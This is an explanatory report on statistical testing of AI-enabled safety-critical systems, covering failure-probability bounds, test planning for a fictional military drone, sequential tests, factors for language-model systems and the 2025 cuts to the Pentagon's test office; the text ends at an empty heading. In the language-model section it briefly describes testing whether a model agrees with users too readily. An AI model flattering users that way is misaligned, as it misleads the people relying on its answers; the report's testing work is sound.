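# Statistical methods for quantifying uncertainty in testing AI-enabled safety-critical systems

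## What a test of an AI-enabled system can show

An AI-enabled system is a machine or service in which a learned model performs an important function. The system includes the hardware, software and human operators as well as the model. Examples are a car that detects pedestrians with a neural network and a clinic's camera with software that checks for eye disease. Before people rely on such a system, testers run it on a sample of the situations it will meet. Statistical methods then help them estimate how often the system will fail in situations outside the sample, and how far that estimate can be trusted.

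Most of these methods are older than AI. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traced the central calculation to engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone in the 1920s, who had to judge whole shipments of components from a few pieces. Benedict, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, needed it for explosive spacecraft parts, which are expensive and are used up when tested. Tests of AI-enabled systems raise much the same worry, because trials are few and a wrong verdict can lead to serious harm. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the 126 cases then in a public database of AI incidents and linked 72 of them to reliability, of which 29 involved deaths or injuries. Such a database shows that failures happen but not how often, because nobody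 files a report when the system works.

### From single failures to a failure probability

When conventional software fails a test, a programmer looks for the faulty line and corrects it. A learned model has no such line, because an algorithm has adjusted a very large number of parameters to handle as many training examples as possible, and nobody knows what each parameter means. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. When it mistakes a cat for a dog, no one can find where the network went wrong, and some errors of this kind will always remain. The user may be quite content with one such error in 10,000 pictures, so a single misclassified cat is weak grounds for rejecting the program.

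How testers found the counterexample also matters. Many test methods search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a model err. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that this search can use up testing effort on inputs that are unrealistic or almost never occur in use. A counterexample can still be valuable if it leads engineers to a whole class of errors, such as those involving pedestrians who push bicycles. The engineers then need to know how often the car will meet such pedestrians.

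A single success proves even less, since a system that fails half the time will pass one trial half the time. A system that succeeds at a task today may also fail at it tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions itself. They ran every task five times with each of 15 models and, where the model allowed it, set the randomness in its word choice to zero. Agents that could solve a task still often failed at least one of the five runs.

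What a tester wants, then, is the failure probability: the chance that the system fails on one use, drawn at random from the situations it will really meet. "Really meet" needs a definition of its own. The operational profile is the list of situations a system will meet in use, with how often each occurs. For image classifiers, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write the relation between the two as a weighted sum. Give each possible input x the value 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, multiply by the probability that x is the next input, and add up:

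p = Σ (probability that x comes next) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0)

The failure probability p depends on the profile, so it can change even if the model stays the same. Wiesbrock's program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would correctly report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would correctly report 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a user there would see 90.7% accuracy, or a failure probability of 9.3%.

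An overall average can also hide much worse performance for one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that must miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million encounters. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion encounters and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about the permitted rate, even though the system misses people with dark skin at twice that rate. The remedy is to set a limit for each group and test each one, which multiplies the number of trials.

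"One use" is an awkward unit for a system that runs continuously, so engineers prefer a failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile, hour or other unit of exposure. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles for a self-driving vehicle and in number of calls for an algorithm inside a larger product.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the testers draw n situations at random from the operational profile and the system handles all of them. If its failure probability is p, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The testers now look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

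(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure and about 0.3% after 1,000.

The limit is an upper confidence bound, which means that the rule used to compute it from test data gives a value at or above the true failure probability in at least a stated share of repeated tests, here 95%. Testers can also use the calculation to plan a test. To show a failure probability below 1%, they set p = 0.01 and solve for n, which gives 298.07, so they need 299 trials, all successful. This is a zero-failure test, which a system passes only if no failure occurs in a number of trials fixed in advance. Testers can easily break the last condition by restarting the count after every failure, and they will then eventually pass any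 system that works at least some of the time.

Halving the failure rate that a test must rule out roughly doubles the number of failure-free trials it needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that target would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

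Testers who cannot run enough trials can instead accept a lower confidence level. Benedict showed that five successes in five trials support a reliability of 90% with 41% confidence, 80% with 67% confidence, or 50% with 97% confidence. All three statements are correct, so a reliability figure is close to meaningless without its confidence level.

### What the test does to good systems

A test can err by passing a bad system or by failing a good one. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, calls the chance of the first error the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. The 299-trial test limits the consumer's risk to 5% for a system that fails exactly 1% of the time, but it does not limit the producer's risk.

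That risk is large. A system that truly fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, passes with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time. These percentages are the test's power, the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Here the difference is between the system's true failure probability and the limit, and a zero-failure test is likely to detect it only when the system is far better than the limit.

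More trials, with a few failures allowed, improve matters. Each plan in the table below keeps the consumer's risk at 5%.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true failure probability of 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

The very good system benefits most. The merely good one still fails more often than it passes, even after twice the testing.

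Truett blames this on requirements that consist of a single number. Suppose the requirement is 90% success and the testers run 50 trials. A system with a 95% success rate passes only 54% of the time if they allow two failures, and 28% of the time if they allow one. Truett proposes that planners name two success rates, one that should pass and one that should fail. If these are 90% and 80%, a test of 86 trials that allows up to 12 failures keeps the risk of a wrong decision at about 10% for each. The plan needs more trials if the two rates are closer together. Where to set them depends on how much a wrong decision would harm each side, which no formula can settle.

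### When the system fails during the test

Often a few failures do occur, and the testers still want a bound. The exact binomial method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the zero-failure argument. Instead of the chance of no failures, it uses the chance of seeing as few failures as the testers saw, or fewer, and finds the p at which that chance is 5%. For one failure in n trials the equation is

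(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of no failure and the second the chance of exactly one. With 299 trials, one failure gives an upper bound of about 1.6% and two failures give about 2.1%, although the observed frequencies are only 0.33% and 0.67%. A small trap awaits anyone who uses a standard software package. Many report a two-sided 95% interval, which divides the 5% between its two ends, and its upper end after 299 clean trials is 1.2% rather than 1%.

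The more familiar error bar, plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable when a test produces few or no failures. It estimates the spread from the observed failures, so with no failures the interval shrinks to nothing and implies perfect certainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such intervals on simulated tests with known true answers. With 100 trials, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also find the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary, and they recommend other methods for comparing language models. Its caution is easier to defend for a safety limit, because it contains the truth at least as often as its stated confidence level, though it requires some extra trials.

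### Confidence, probability and a model's own score

The probability that a system is good enough, given that it passed, depends partly on the mix of systems tested, so a 95% confidence bound does not mean the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose 1,000 systems take the 299-trial test, and 900 of them fail in 1% of trials while the other 100 fail in 0.1%. About 45 of the poor systems and 74 of the good ones will pass. Only 5% of the poor systems pass, as the test intends, but they make up about 38% of all the systems that pass.

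Bayesian statistics makes that dependence explicit. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs about the failure probability before the test, and updates it with the test data. Benedict worked through the case of a prior in which every failure probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 299 trials without a failure, the probability that the true value is below 1% is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. This almost matches the confidence level, which helps to explain why people confuse the two. The match depends on that prior, and evidence from earlier versions or simulation may justify a very different one.

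In machine learning, "confidence" can also mean the score that many models attach to each output, such as 0.98 for "pedestrian". This score applies to one image, whereas an upper confidence bound applies to the whole stream of images that the system will meet. The two are related only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. On one of the two sets of tasks, however, the scores had become no better at distinguishing successes from failures. A calibrated model can also be unreliable. If it gives every answer a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but has a failure probability of 40%. Checking calibration also requires testing the model on a sample, so the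 result is subject to sampling uncertainty.

### Four assumptions

The 299-trial calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble operating conditions, that the system does not change, and that testers judge each outcome correctly. A record with no failures does not show whether these assumptions hold.

The testers can multiply 1 − p by itself n times only if the trials are independent. Suppose 300 test images come from 30 drives, ten from each, and the system gets all ten images from a drive right or all ten wrong because they share the same light and weather. The testers then effectively have 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage. In their simulations, a standard correction for such clusters also fell short of its nominal coverage when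 the samples were small.

Developers tend to collect balanced data, with similar numbers of every category, because they want a model that copes with all of them. Such data may not resemble the operational profile, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their paper on classifiers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain because the fixed set was chosen by chance. In NIST's worked example, some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Testers sometimes depart from the operational profile on purpose, in designed experiments that vary conditions systematically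 to estimate the effect of each. They must then reweight the results by the operational profile before quoting a failure probability.

The bound also applies to only one version of the system. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) ties the rule of three to a fixed configuration and stated sampling assumptions. In principle, retraining the model or replacing a camera resets the count to zero. The system's environment can also change while its software stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues mention databases that move and data formats that change after an agent has passed its tests.

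Judging the outcomes of a test is often hard. One of the two task sets that Rabanser and colleagues used had 50 airline customer-service tasks, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Most of the agents had been scored too low. In a safety test, the dangerous mistake is to miss failures. If the judges overlook half of them, 299 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. Medicine has long faced this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that reviewers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for serious harm, how many patients they followed and for how long, before accepting that a drug caused none.

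### Residual risk

A system that passes its test still carries residual risk, which is the probability and severity of harm that remain after testing and safeguards, including what the test could not rule out. If a system has no failures in 299 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%, so a clinic that uses it 10,000 times a year could see 100 failures a year without contradicting the bound. How much harm those failures cause depends on what they do to patients and whether a doctor would catch them, and testers also need evidence of how often doctors do.

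Rabanser and colleagues compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the expected severity when it does. They exclude this risk from their overall reliability score because a good average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe the next. Engineers who must defend a decision to use a system bring such matters together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The 299 trials can be part of that evidence, but the engineers must then give reasons to believe that the trials were independent and resembled real use, that the system in service is the one tested, and that the testers would have noticed a failure.

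## A military test with few runs

Suppose the US Department of Defense wants to buy a small reconnaissance drone with software that recognises vehicles on the ground and labels them for an operator. The drone and its figures are fictional, but the testing rules are real. The testers can carry out 32 live runs. In each run they place a vehicle on a test range, fly the drone towards it and record how the software labels it. They would learn little from a zero-failure test, because even 32 runs without a failure would only bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability down to about 9%. They can learn more from a designed experiment, in which they vary the conditions according to a plan.

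### The decision and the rules

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally tested systems in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a design against its technical specifications. In operational testing, people similar to the eventual users try to carry out a mission with the system under realistic conditions.

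The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the binding rules for operational tests of AI. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's software does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to July 2026, still includes the manual and shows no changes to it.

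Under the manual, testers must judge the model as part of the whole system, including its users. They also keep an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data and that the developers never see. This dataset must resemble real operations and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also define what would make their test adequate. One criterion in the manual is whether the test data include the combinations of features found in operations. For instance, a set of images may include many woodland scenes and many night scenes but none of woodland at night.

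The manual sets no minimum number of runs, confidence level or power, so the testers have to justify their own. They start from the decision the test will inform. In the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a panel of experts reviewed the Pentagon's methods and found no evidence of a methodical approach to test planning. The panel wanted operational tests to focus more on finding deficiencies and less on certifying that a system meets its requirements. The Department must decide whether to buy the drone in quantity, and also whether to restrict it to daylight or open ground. An overall average is not enough to decide on those restrictions.

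### What to measure and what to vary

The response is the outcome that testers record for each run. They could record whether the software labels the vehicle correctly, or the distance at which it first gives the correct label and keeps to it. The National Research Council panel preferred continuous measures, such as distance, where available, because a missile's miss distance carries more information than a hit or miss.

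A badly chosen response can reward the wrong behaviour. The Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a detector for chemical attacks. If its developers are paid only for detecting attacks, they will tend to train a model with so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. Similarly, software that labels every vehicle a tank would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed tanks.

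Testers therefore need both recall, the share of real tanks that the software labels as tanks, and precision, the share of its tank labels that are correct. Precision depends on the operational profile. Suppose the software labels 90% of tanks correctly and mislabels 5% of civilian trucks as tanks. About 95% of its tank labels are correct where tanks and trucks are equally common, but only about 15% are correct where one vehicle in 100 is a tank.

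Next come the factors, which are the conditions that may affect the response, and their levels, which are the settings at which to test each one. The drone's testers choose four factors with two levels each:

- light: day or night
- weather: clear or hazy
- clutter: open or wooded ground
- target type: tank or civilian truck

The testers cannot control everything else, so they record the wind, the temperature and the operator's experience, and allow for them in the analysis. They also agree beforehand what counts as a valid run. Otherwise someone with a stake in the result could argue afterwards that a failed run should not count because the data link was poor.

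### Choosing the runs

Four factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A full factorial design includes all of them, and with 32 runs the testers can fly each one twice. To estimate the effect of light, they compare the average result of the 16 night runs with that of the 16 day runs. Both groups have the same mix of weather, clutter and target type, so these factors do not distort the comparison. The same 32 runs also let them estimate the effects of the other three factors. Changing one factor at a time would need many more runs for the same precision.

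A full factorial also reveals interactions, which occur when the effect of one factor depends on another. Haze might reduce the drone's performance slightly by day but severely at night. Repeating each combination shows how much results vary when none of the four factors changes, and the testers need that figure to judge whether any effect is real.

The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so ten factors would need 1,024 runs. A fractional factorial design uses only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. The table shows eight of the drone's 16 combinations.

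| Run | Light | Weather | Clutter | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | open | truck |
| 2 | night | clear | open | tank |
| 3 | day | hazy | open | tank |
| 4 | night | hazy | open | truck |
| 5 | day | clear | wooded | tank |
| 6 | night | clear | wooded | truck |
| 7 | day | hazy | wooded | truck |
| 8 | night | hazy | wooded | tank |

Each factor still has four runs at each level, and every pair of settings, such as night with haze, occurs twice. The testers can therefore estimate all four main effects if interactions among three factors are negligible. But they cannot tell certain interactions apart, which statisticians call aliased. For example, if haze degrades performance more at night than by day, the results will look the same as if woodland hid tanks better than it hid trucks. The testers can separate these effects by flying the other eight combinations.

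Testers with very few runs may only want to know whether some combination of conditions breaks the system. A covering array is a set of runs in which every combination of, say, two settings occurs at least once. For the drone, five runs are enough to cover every pair. In one, the testers fly by day in clear air over open ground with a truck, and in each of the other four they keep exactly one of those settings and change the rest. For ten two-level factors, six runs can cover every pair. The manual recommends combinatorial testing, which includes covering arrays. The method works well for software faults that appear every time two settings occur together, but it is poor at estimating rates. If the drone mislabels vehicles in 20% of night runs in haze, a single run in those conditions has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

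Some conditions, such as the height of the sun or the share of a vehicle hidden by leaves, vary continuously. A two-level design would miss a sudden drop in performance between its levels. Space-filling designs spread runs across the whole range. In a Latin hypercube with 32 runs, testers divide the range of every factor into 32 slices and use each slice once. They can fit a curve to the results and see roughly where performance drops. Such designs suit simulators, in which testers can set the sun to any angle. The designs are awkward to use on a test range, and without repeated runs it is hard to distinguish a real drop from noise.

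All these plans address the problem of understanding performance in many scenarios from very few runs. The National Research Council panel named this "Dubin's challenge" after Henry Dubin, technical director of the Army's operational test command. The panel proposed using a statistical model to share information across scenarios. In its example, testers fire one missile with smoke and one without at each of four distances. If they treat the eight results separately, each estimate has the full variance of a single shot. If they assume that smoke adds the same error at every distance, the variance falls to 62.5% of that. If they also assume that error increases linearly with distance, it falls to 47.5% or 27.5%, depending on the scenario.

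The gain for the drone could be larger. Averaging two runs per combination halves the variance of a single run. If the four factors do not interact, all 32 runs help to estimate every combination, and each estimate is as precise as if the testers had flown that combination 6.4 times. If the factors interact, the estimates will be precise but wrong. The analysis therefore includes a check for interactions, although a small test can reveal only large ones.

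### How many runs a measure needs

Before they commit to a response, the testers should work out how much power it gives the test. Suppose they record only correct and incorrect labels, and they want to notice if the rate of correct identification falls from 90% by day to 80% at night. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and want 80% power. The number of runs needed in each half of the design is

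n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error and the 80% power. The term in square brackets represents the random variation in each half, and the denominator is the square of the difference to detect. The testers would need 392 runs but have 32.

Now suppose that they record the distance of the first correct label, which varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 300 metres. To detect an average loss of one standard deviation they need, in each half,

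n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (300 / 300)² ≈ 16

This fits their budget exactly.

However, comparing 196 runs with 16 exaggerates the benefit of recording distance, because a loss of 300 metres is a bigger change than a fall from 90% to 80%. A fair comparison needs a link between the two measures. If a run succeeds when the correct label comes at 1,500 metres or more, and the distances follow a normal distribution, then a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% corresponds to a loss of about 132 metres. Testers need about 81 runs per half to detect that loss from distances. A loss of 300 metres would cut the success rate from 90% to 61%, and testers who recorded only success or failure would need about 31 runs per half to detect it. For the same change in performance, recording distance therefore cuts the number of runs by half or somewhat more.

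In a small test, using distances instead of successes and failures can decide whether the runs are worth flying. With 16 runs in each half, the testers have an 80% chance of detecting the 300-metre loss from distances, but only about a 50% chance from successes and failures. For the 132-metre loss, the chances are only about 24% and 12%. If a loss of that size would matter in combat, the testers should say before the test that 32 runs are too few.

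Distance has drawbacks too. On some runs the software may never give the correct label, and the analysts must keep those runs in the data as failures at every distance flown. Distance also doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a truck for a tank. Even with no such mistakes in the 16 truck runs, the upper confidence bound on that error rate is 17%. For a tighter bound the testers need the independent test dataset, which can contain thousands of images, although images alone cannot show how the camera, data link and operator work together. The score that the software attaches to each label is another continuous measure, but the software can give a wrong label a high score.

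The Army used the same arithmetic to plan a test comparing the Longbow Apache helicopter with the older Apache. Its planners wanted to detect a rise in the chance of a hit from 50% to 60%, with a 10% risk of error in each direction. According to the National Research Council panel, they calculated that they needed 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter. The panel added that budgets for major systems often cannot cover that many, so officials negotiate a much smaller test. Earlier test data can sometimes make up part of the shortfall.

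### Flying order, analysis and report

If the crew flew all the day runs before the night runs, its growing skill would make the software look better at night than it is. Testers guard against this by randomizing the order of the runs, or by balancing it so that each condition comes early and late equally often.

The testers cannot fully randomize the order of the drone's runs, because they cannot control haze and switching between day and night after every run would stretch the flights over 16 days. They will have to fly in sessions. The runs in a session share the same air, crew and camera settings, so the testers must estimate the effect of light by comparing several day sessions with several night sessions. If sessions differ much from one another, the calculation above overstates the power to detect effects of light and weather. Clutter and target type can change within a session, so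 tests of their effects keep most of their power.

The testers should write down the analysis before they fly. In the panel's experience, analysts usually compared overall averages with the requirement, which hid the effect of each condition. Suppose the drone's software recognises vehicles at 2,000 metres by day and 1,600 at night. If sessions differ little, the 95% interval for the loss of range at night runs from about 180 to 620 metres. The buyer can conclude from this that darkness reduces the range, but not whether the reduction is small or large. Testing four main effects and six interactions between pairs also requires ten comparisons. Even if no factor had any effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one comparison passed the usual 5% test, so the testers should name in advance the few that bear on the decision.

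Half the test runs take place at night, but the share of missions flown at night may be different. The plain average over the test is 1,800 metres, but if one mission in five takes place at night, the average in service would be 1,920 metres. The report should give this weighted average along with the separate results for day and night. The Department of Defense manual also requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and explain why they believe the system will perform across the full range of operating conditions, including those they did not test. The plan must state whether and when the developers will retrain the model, because a retrained model may need new tests.

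### Stopping early

Testers may not need all their runs if the early results are clear. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for such cases in 1945. After each run, the testers accept the system, reject it or continue testing. Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* also describes these three options.

Suppose a failure probability of 5% is acceptable for the drone and 15% is not, and the testers tolerate a 10% risk of a wrong decision in either case. They keep a running ratio of the probability of the results at 15% to their probability at 5%, starting at 1. A failure is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 3. A success is slightly less likely at 15%, so each success multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. The testers reject the drone if the ratio reaches 9 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/9.

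Wald's test rejects the drone if its first two runs fail, since each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and the rejection threshold is 9. It accepts the drone if the first 20 runs all succeed. After one failure, the drone needs 30 successes in total to be accepted. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 60, with up to five failures allowed, to keep both risks at 10%. Wald's test takes about 38 runs on average if the true failure probability is 5% and about 31 if it is 15%. A single test can last much longer, so planners usually set a maximum number of runs, which changes the risks slightly.

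Looking at the results repeatedly without such a rule makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose darkness makes no difference, and analysts apply an ordinary 5% significance test as the data come in, stopping as soon as they find an effect. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one look, about 14% with five evenly spaced looks, and about 25% with 20. It rises because random variation could produce a significant result at any look. Wald's limits allow for repeated looks. If the drone truly fails 5% of the time, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 9 is at most one in nine, however often the testers look.

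The National Research Council panel thought that sequential tests could save a lot of money, but saw why operational testers seldom used them. Someone has to analyse each result quickly, and the Army must book soldiers and test ranges without knowing how long it will need them. Stopping early can also unbalance a factorial design. The drone's testers could fly in balanced blocks of eight, like the one in the table, and check the ratio only after each block. This takes a few extra runs but does not weaken the one-in-nine limit. They would also need to weight the conditions by the operational profile, because the 5% and 15% refer to failures in real use.

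### Factors for systems built on language models

The manual excludes generative AI, a growing class of military software. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), a former Army evaluator, tried to supply a list of factors, the first thing a test planner would need for such software. The model case is a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents.

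The factors fall into five groups. Users differ in expertise, workload and time available, and their prompts may contain jargon, typing errors or false assumptions. Tasks range from looking up a definition to weighing evidence. The documents may be poor scans, have tables that run across pages, or contradict one another. The system itself changes with each update. Answers differ in how many sources the software must combine, and sometimes the software should respond that the documents do not contain the answer.

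O'Brien turned several of these factors into small experiments. Testers can ask the same question with and without a typing error, so that only the error differs. To check whether a model agrees with users too readily, they can include questions that rest on a false premise or whose correct answer is "no". They can also plant obsolete documents in the collection, or ask about topics it does not cover, and count how often the system invents an answer.

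O'Brien acknowledges that even a short list of factors yields too many combinations to test, so the designs described above are useful here too. With ten two-level factors, a suitably chosen 32 of the 1,024 possible prompts keep the main effects separate from interactions between pairs. Prompts cost less than drone flights, so testers can repeat each one several times. They have to clear the conversation between trials, because earlier questions can influence later answers and make the trials dependent. Scoring is harder to do cheaply. O'Brien accepts a language model as judge for simple recall questions but prefers a jury of human experts for summaries and reasoning, because errors by the judge distort the measured failure rate.

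### Failures between the test points

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that designed experiments, covering arrays and fitted response curves may all make a learned model look more predictable than it is and miss its worst failures. Analysts who test at a few points and draw a line between them assume that performance changes smoothly. This is reasonable for an aircraft, whose behaviour changes abruptly only where physics predicts, such as near the speed of sound. A learned model may respond very differently to two almost identical images, and no theory predicts where this will happen.

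The objection is strong against predictions for untested conditions but weaker against averages. If the drone's software fails completely in 1% of the scenes it will meet, 32 randomly chosen scenes will include none of them about 72% of the time. The testers can still get a fair estimate of the difference between the day and night averages if they draw the location, approach angle and camouflage at random for each run, even when performance changes abruptly from scene to scene. They do not have to assume smoothness, because they are not predicting any particular scene. The guidebook itself acknowledges that traditional designed experiments may be adequate for average performance.

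For the worst case, it recommends an adversarial search, in which testers use each result to choose the next input and move towards conditions where the model does badly. This takes far more trials than a test range can provide, so the search tools need a simulator that officials have approved for the purpose. Testers can then stage some of the failures they find with a real vehicle. If the simulator lacks a real-world detail that the model relies on, the search can find failures that don't happen in the real world and miss others that do.

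A search also gives no failure probability. Suppose it reveals that the drone's software labels trucks with roof racks as tanks when the sun is low. The testers still have to find out how often the drone will meet such trucks in such light. If it does so on one mission in 200, this fault adds at most half a percentage point to the failure probability, an increase too small for 32 live runs to detect. The Department might still forbid flights at sunset, because the error could lead to an attack on a civilian truck.

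## The Pentagon's cuts and the reasons given for testing less

The US Army, Navy and Air Force run the operational tests of weapons they want to buy. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), separate from the services, to oversee these tests. By law, the operational test plan of every major weapons programme needs the office's approval. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half.

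### What the Pentagon cut

Hegseth gave the order in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a two-page memorandum. He limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military staff, and told contractors to stop work within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

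The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The cyber programme got back to nine of its original ten posts, while land warfare fell from 19 to four and then rose to five. Press accounts of the same audit, such as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), put the starting figure at 126 posts, 106 of them filled. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two counts. By June 2025 the office had lost either 66% or 76% of its authorised civilian posts, depending on which starting figure is right.

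The list of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. In the four years before the cuts it had stayed between 237 and 266. The loss of staff explains only part of the drop. Some programmes had finished testing, ended or merged, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Coverage is thinnest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for getting new equipment to troops. In February 2026 the list included 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

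The remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that stored it had stopped work. They believe weapons with undocumented shortcomings are now more likely to reach troops. GAO did not identify any case of this, but a smaller office is also less likely to notice one.

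By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had taken its annual reports off its public website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied in a letter that the reports were unclassified and that Congress had always meant the public to have them (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The security argument has some merit because a test report is partly a list of weaknesses, but it is a poor reason to remove reports that anyone could have copied for years. On 17 August, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the files were still on the website and only the links had been removed, and it posted its own copies.

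The Pentagon's oversight of AI has also had staffing problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined the office that leads the department's work on AI and oversees its safety and trustworthiness. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The division responsible for this oversight had by then filled three of its ten posts, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI system each. Four had not identified their system's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. GAO warned against generalising from ten cases. Even if they were a random sample, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share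 of anywhere from 7% to 65% of all systems. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

### The argument from speed

In November 2025 Hegseth said at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a better weapon must fight with a worse one in the meantime, so a delay can lead to deaths, just as a defect can.

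Critics doubt that this was the whole motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited sources who said DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had partly triggered the cuts. Warren and Norcross complained that the Pentagon had released no study justifying the cuts or the savings. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging".

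Whatever the motive, the argument for testing less needs evidence that testing slows weapons down. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an earlier audit, offers some support. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and programme officials often blamed problems discovered in tests. GAO puts more of the blame on unrealistic plans, whose flaws the tests then expose. It also criticises testing at the end of development, because troops then learn about a weapon's limits when the design is already hard to change. GAO recommends that testers join a programme at the start and test in short, repeated cycles. Some delays have nothing to do with the number of trials. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had typically kept their findings from the programme until someone signed the final report.

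Hegseth's trade also requires comparing the new weapon with the one troops have now. That comparison depends on an estimate of how often the new weapon fails, which requires testing. The remaining reasons for testing less, or without a statistical plan, are more specific. Officials state some of them openly, while others are visible mainly in what testers and buyers do.

### Small samples and missing data

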